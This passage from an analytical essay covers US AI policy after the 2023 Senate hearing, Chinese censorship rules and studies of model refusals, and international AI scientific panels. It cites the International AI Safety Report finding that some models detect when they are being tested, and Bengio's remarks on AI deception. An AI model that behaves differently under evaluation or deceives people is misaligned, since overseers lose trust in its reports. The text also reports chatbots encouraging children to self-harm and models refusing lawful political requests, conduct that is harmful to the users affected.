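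The proposal also raises Ossoff's question about the threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Three and a half years after Altman told Ossoff that capability was the more accurate basis for a threshold, two leading companies still disagreed on how to measure it.

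### Proposals in Congress since the hearing

Blumenthal and Hawley at first supported licensing. In September 2023, their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* proposed that an independent body license the developers of the most advanced models. It also included rules that Montgomery might have supported, such as requiring companies to tell people when AI is used to make decisions about them and giving people a right to have a human review those decisions.

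Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 was less ambitious. It would set up a risk evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to submit information about a product before deploying it, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley was now sponsoring a role for an agency, although he had told the witnesses that agencies end up serving the industries they regulate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

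A rival draft from September 2026 had more powerful backers: John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described its terms before the negotiators published a text. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

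A licence requires a company to persuade the agency before it can release a model, whereas a power to block releases requires the government to find the danger in time and defend its decision in court. This makes Blumenthal's warning about resources more serious, because an understaffed licensing office delays releases, while an understaffed blocking office lets them through. The negotiators may have seen this problem. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

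Marcus's idea of a Cabinet-level body also found sponsors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that September to create a federal agency for advanced AI. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) calls the agency a "Department of AI". The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which Marcus had not requested at the hearing.

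### Coons's own proposals

Coons has mostly pursued disclosure. In December 2025, after reports of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves, he signed a letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and two makers of companion chatbots, Character.AI and Luka. The senators asked the companies to commit to timely and consistent safety disclosures and to study chatbots' long-term effects on users' wellbeing (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). They described system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, abilities and known risks, as the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Blumenthal had asked Altman about such labels in 2023, and Altman had liked the idea. Coons (2025) wrote on social media that transparency helps ensure safety and creates the public trust that innovation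 needs.

Coons has also tried to regulate a particular use of AI. In June 2026 he and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill on safeguards for AI in the Department of Defense, according to his office's *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). The bill's focus on one user and one field resembles Montgomery's approach.

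By September Coons sounded more alarmed. When a CNN host asked whether the country had sleepwalked into a crisis, he replied that it was "actively running into" one (Raw Story, *Cannot afford to miss this moment*, 2026). He again cited the failure to regulate social media, and said Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were all calling for safeguards because they were "scared by their own inventions." He hoped Congress would respond before a disaster.

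Ten days later, Coons introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act with fellow Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma. Britt announced it as "AI Safety and Transparency Legislation" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The same four senators had signed the December letter requesting disclosure, and the bill would legally require it of certain AI companies. The FTC would enforce the requirement, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

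A disclosure duty is much weaker than a licence. It lets the FTC act against a company that hides a danger, but a company that reports the danger honestly can go ahead with the release. That would not satisfy the groups that had written to Senate leaders the week before. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal safety standards, and they ask for mandatory independent audits. In the meantime, disclosure doesn't require the government to decide in advance what level of safety is enough, and it would give a future licensing agency information to work from.

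Coons chose the FTC as the enforcer, as Montgomery might have done. In 2023 he told her that existing regulators lacked powers and resources. A disclosure law would give the FTC a power it needs, but the agency would also need staff who can tell whether a company's account of its model is true, and Congress would have to fund them.

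## Whose values, and which international body: China, democracy and the exchange with Gary Marcus

Before he asked Montgomery about the EU, Coons told her that the Chinese were insisting that their AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party". He asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy." Montgomery discussed the EU's draft law, elections and existing regulators, but did not address this part of his question.

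Altman came closer to the subject later in the hearing, when he told Booker that the values AI systems follow, and the bounds on them, must be set "by society as a whole, by governments as a whole." The phrase about governments does not distinguish democratic from authoritarian ones, so the Chinese government could agree with it.

### What China requires

Coons was describing draft rules for generative AI that China's internet regulator had published on April 11, 2023, five weeks before the hearing. Under the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), AI-generated content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values". It could not contain subversion of state power, harm to national unity or false information, among other things. The draft covered research and development as well as public services,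 so Coons was right to speak of AI "being developed in China".

The final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on August 15, 2023. They are narrower, exempting companies and research institutions that do not offer their AI to the mainland public. Services offered to the public must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values". If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration required before launch, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. A public chatbot in China therefore needs something close to the advance permission that Altman recommended to Kennedy, and its political content is one of the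 tests.

The twelve official core socialist values include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. Researchers can't tell from this list what a compliant chatbot will refuse to discuss, so they have to test the models.

### How Chinese models answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. According to CEIAS's summary, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with at most 3% for Western models. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology cannot fully explain it.

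Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of the same requests set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, laid out a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

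The Chinese models often refused to help users who supported the government. Across all settings, they refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in its favour, compared with 41.7% of requests only to criticise it. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about collective action than about complaints.

The experiment does not show that the 2023 rules caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data and in their developers' other choices. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, possibly because organising in China could endanger the user.

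In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often some of the models wrote the post without weakening the claim.

| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
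|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 is the important exception, because its developer works under the same Chinese law. American models are not free of Beijing's influence either. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to Beijing when they answered in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that all these models learn from Chinese text that includes state media, so a government's values can reach a foreign model without any order to its developer.

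### Chinese models in American products

In 2023 the Chinese rules mattered mainly to people in China. Since then, Chinese companies have released many strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In scientific papers that use a single family of models, Chinese models account for 60.5% of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

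A downloaded model includes any censorship it learned in training, but not the filters on its developer's servers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own service refused 20 financial questions put to Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all of them through another company's service. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature in the models themselves, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

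The evidence conflicts on whether a model trained on a Chinese model's answers inherits its censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that generated a claim that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model derived from it generated the opposite claim.

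This hardly matters for an American company that answers questions about bookings. Even in the financial test, only 18 of 23,736 attempts ended in a lasting refusal, and most of these concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. It matters more for a product that summarises news or helps students with history, where slanted answers are a bigger problem than refusals because users are less likely to notice them. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. A company can keep its data from the developer by running a Chinese model on its own servers, but, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out, it still needs an independent check of what the model learned.

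Coons's own policy on China has focused on hardware. At a later hearing, according to his office, he called for continued limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and promoted the bipartisan SAFE Chips Act. Such limits may slow Chinese developers, but they don't change the values in a model that Americans have already downloaded.

### If governments set the values

Coons wanted AI that strengthens democracy, and Altman wanted governments to help choose the values AI follows. Together, these wishes come uncomfortably close to what Coons objected to in China, a state using AI to promote its own political system. An elected government may also be tempted to treat criticism of itself as harmful, so favoring democratic values does not remove the concern.

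Altman's answer was to let each user choose within the wide bounds he had described to Coons. He told Padilla that OpenAI hoped to draw those bounds from "a representative set of values from around the world". Liu and colleagues' method can test how wide the bounds are in politics by comparing how a model treats the same request about different governments. Their foreign cities included Washington and Atlanta, so the "foreign" requests were domestic for the American models, which refused none. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China.

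But someone has to set the bounds, and a majority could vote for narrow ones, so limits on the state's power over speech are the most important safeguard. A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that fails to uphold official values. The First Amendment generally prevents the US government from imposing such a requirement on publishers, but how far that protection extends to AI is less certain. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech.

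### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

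The exception for users fits Altman's idea of wide bounds. The rest of the order is less neutral than the name of its principle suggests. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and names no counterpart on the right, so a company that wants a contract can guess that left-leaning bias is the kind that will get it into trouble. The public also had little part in the decision, because Trump didn't need a vote in Congress. A later president can revoke the order just as easily.

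The order differs from the Chinese rules mainly in scope. It covers what the government buys and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A company can turn down the contract and still sell to everyone else. This protection is weaker if the company trains one model for all its customers, because terms written for federal agencies may then shape the answers the public gets.

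The Chinese draft also required content to be "true and accurate". In either country, the danger of such a requirement depends on who decides what is true and whether a developer can challenge that decision in an independent court.

### Asking the public

Altman told Booker that the material for aligning a model, which might be an "AI constitution", had to come "very broadly from society." Five months later, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, published an experiment along those lines. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the population, voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own, using the online platform Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

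The team turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one model on each. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

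The experiment shows that a company can train a good model on principles from the public, but not how to settle a political disagreement, because the team left out statements that divided people. Participants split over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, the kind of question on which political systems differ, so neither view entered the constitution.

OpenAI tried a different method in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested requests and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by the company's Model Spec, and looked for disagreements. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI clarified some passages where they did not. It declined to relax its limits on political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.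 That may have been wise, but both experiments were consultations in which the company chose the participants, the method and what to do with the results.

### Coons and Marcus

Coons asked Marcus which international bodies were best placed to bring countries together on responsible standards. Others had already mentioned CERN and nuclear energy. Coons said he was worried about "proliferation and nonproliferation" and suggested the IPCC. He said it had provided "a scientific baseline" on climate change, so that countries that disagree about strategy still share an understanding of what is happening.

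Marcus replied that he was "still feeling my way on that issue" and that global politics was not his specialty. He thought the UN should have a strong voice and mentioned the guidelines of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. He also named the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. He did not feel qualified to say which model was right.

It was an honest answer, but it left out the hardest part of the question, which was Coons's request for a body that "could also reflect our values." China belongs to the UN and UNESCO, so neither is likely to promote the values that Coons wanted to defend against China's. The OECD's AI principles refer to democratic values, but China is not an OECD member. Coons would probably have needed one forum for agreeing on facts with China and another for agreeing on values with allies. The United States did not belong to UNESCO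 on the day of the hearing. It rejoined two months later and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

Marcus had been bolder earlier in the hearing, when he told Durbin he wanted an international agency for AI. He thought companies would support one because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Moonshot's filter suggests that a company can satisfy a national rule in a way that costs less than training a new model, which weakens the incentive to support an agency. Governments that disagree about political speech may also want chatbots to behave differently in each country.

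### The IPCC, CERN and the IAEA

The three institutions the speakers had in mind do different jobs. The IPCC's scientists assess published studies rather than doing new research, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This approval process is slow, but it makes the conclusions harder for a government to disown.

CERN is a physics research laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Marcus wanted something similarly "global, international, and neutral" for AI safety. Such a laboratory might discover why models misbehave, but it would have no authority over the companies that make them.

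The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and accounts for the material there to verify that countries are not diverting it to weapons. Altman cited the agency to Durbin as proof that international control is possible. He added that the United States could set standards for other countries to adopt, because it has power over AI companies and advanced chips are in limited supply.

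Coons's concern about proliferation calls for a body like the IAEA, but he proposed the IPCC as a model, which can warn governments but cannot inspect anyone. A shared assessment could still be a useful first step, since countries are unlikely to accept inspections for a danger they do not believe in. AI would also be harder to inspect than uranium in one respect, because anyone with access to a trained model can copy it, while uranium is difficult to make and move. Large data centres are easier to find and count than copies of a model, so Altman's point about chips is the strongest part of his comparison.

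### Two scientific assessments

Two UN bodies now resemble Coons's suggestion. In August 2025, a General Assembly resolution, described by Fudan University, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel supplies evidence, and governments meet regularly at the Dialogue to discuss policy. UNESCO, which Marcus had named, helps run the Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026).

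The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. On July 1, 2026, they released a preliminary report covering subjects from economics and security to culture and child safety. They warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). The first full report is due in 2027 and will inform the next Dialogue, in New York that May, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded.

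The International AI Safety Report is older and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Bengio chairs it too, so similar warnings from the two bodies are not entirely independent. More than 100 experts contribute, with advice from nominees of about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The second edition, from February 2026, found that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests that Altman recommended less reliable. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

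Neither body needs governments to approve its findings line by line. This lets them work much faster than the IPCC, which takes years to complete each full assessment, but it also makes their conclusions easier for a government to ignore.

The United States has distanced itself from both. It let the resolution creating the UN panel pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans nevertheless serve on it. That month, the United States also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, though it had backed the first. In January, Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC, which Coons had held up as a model.
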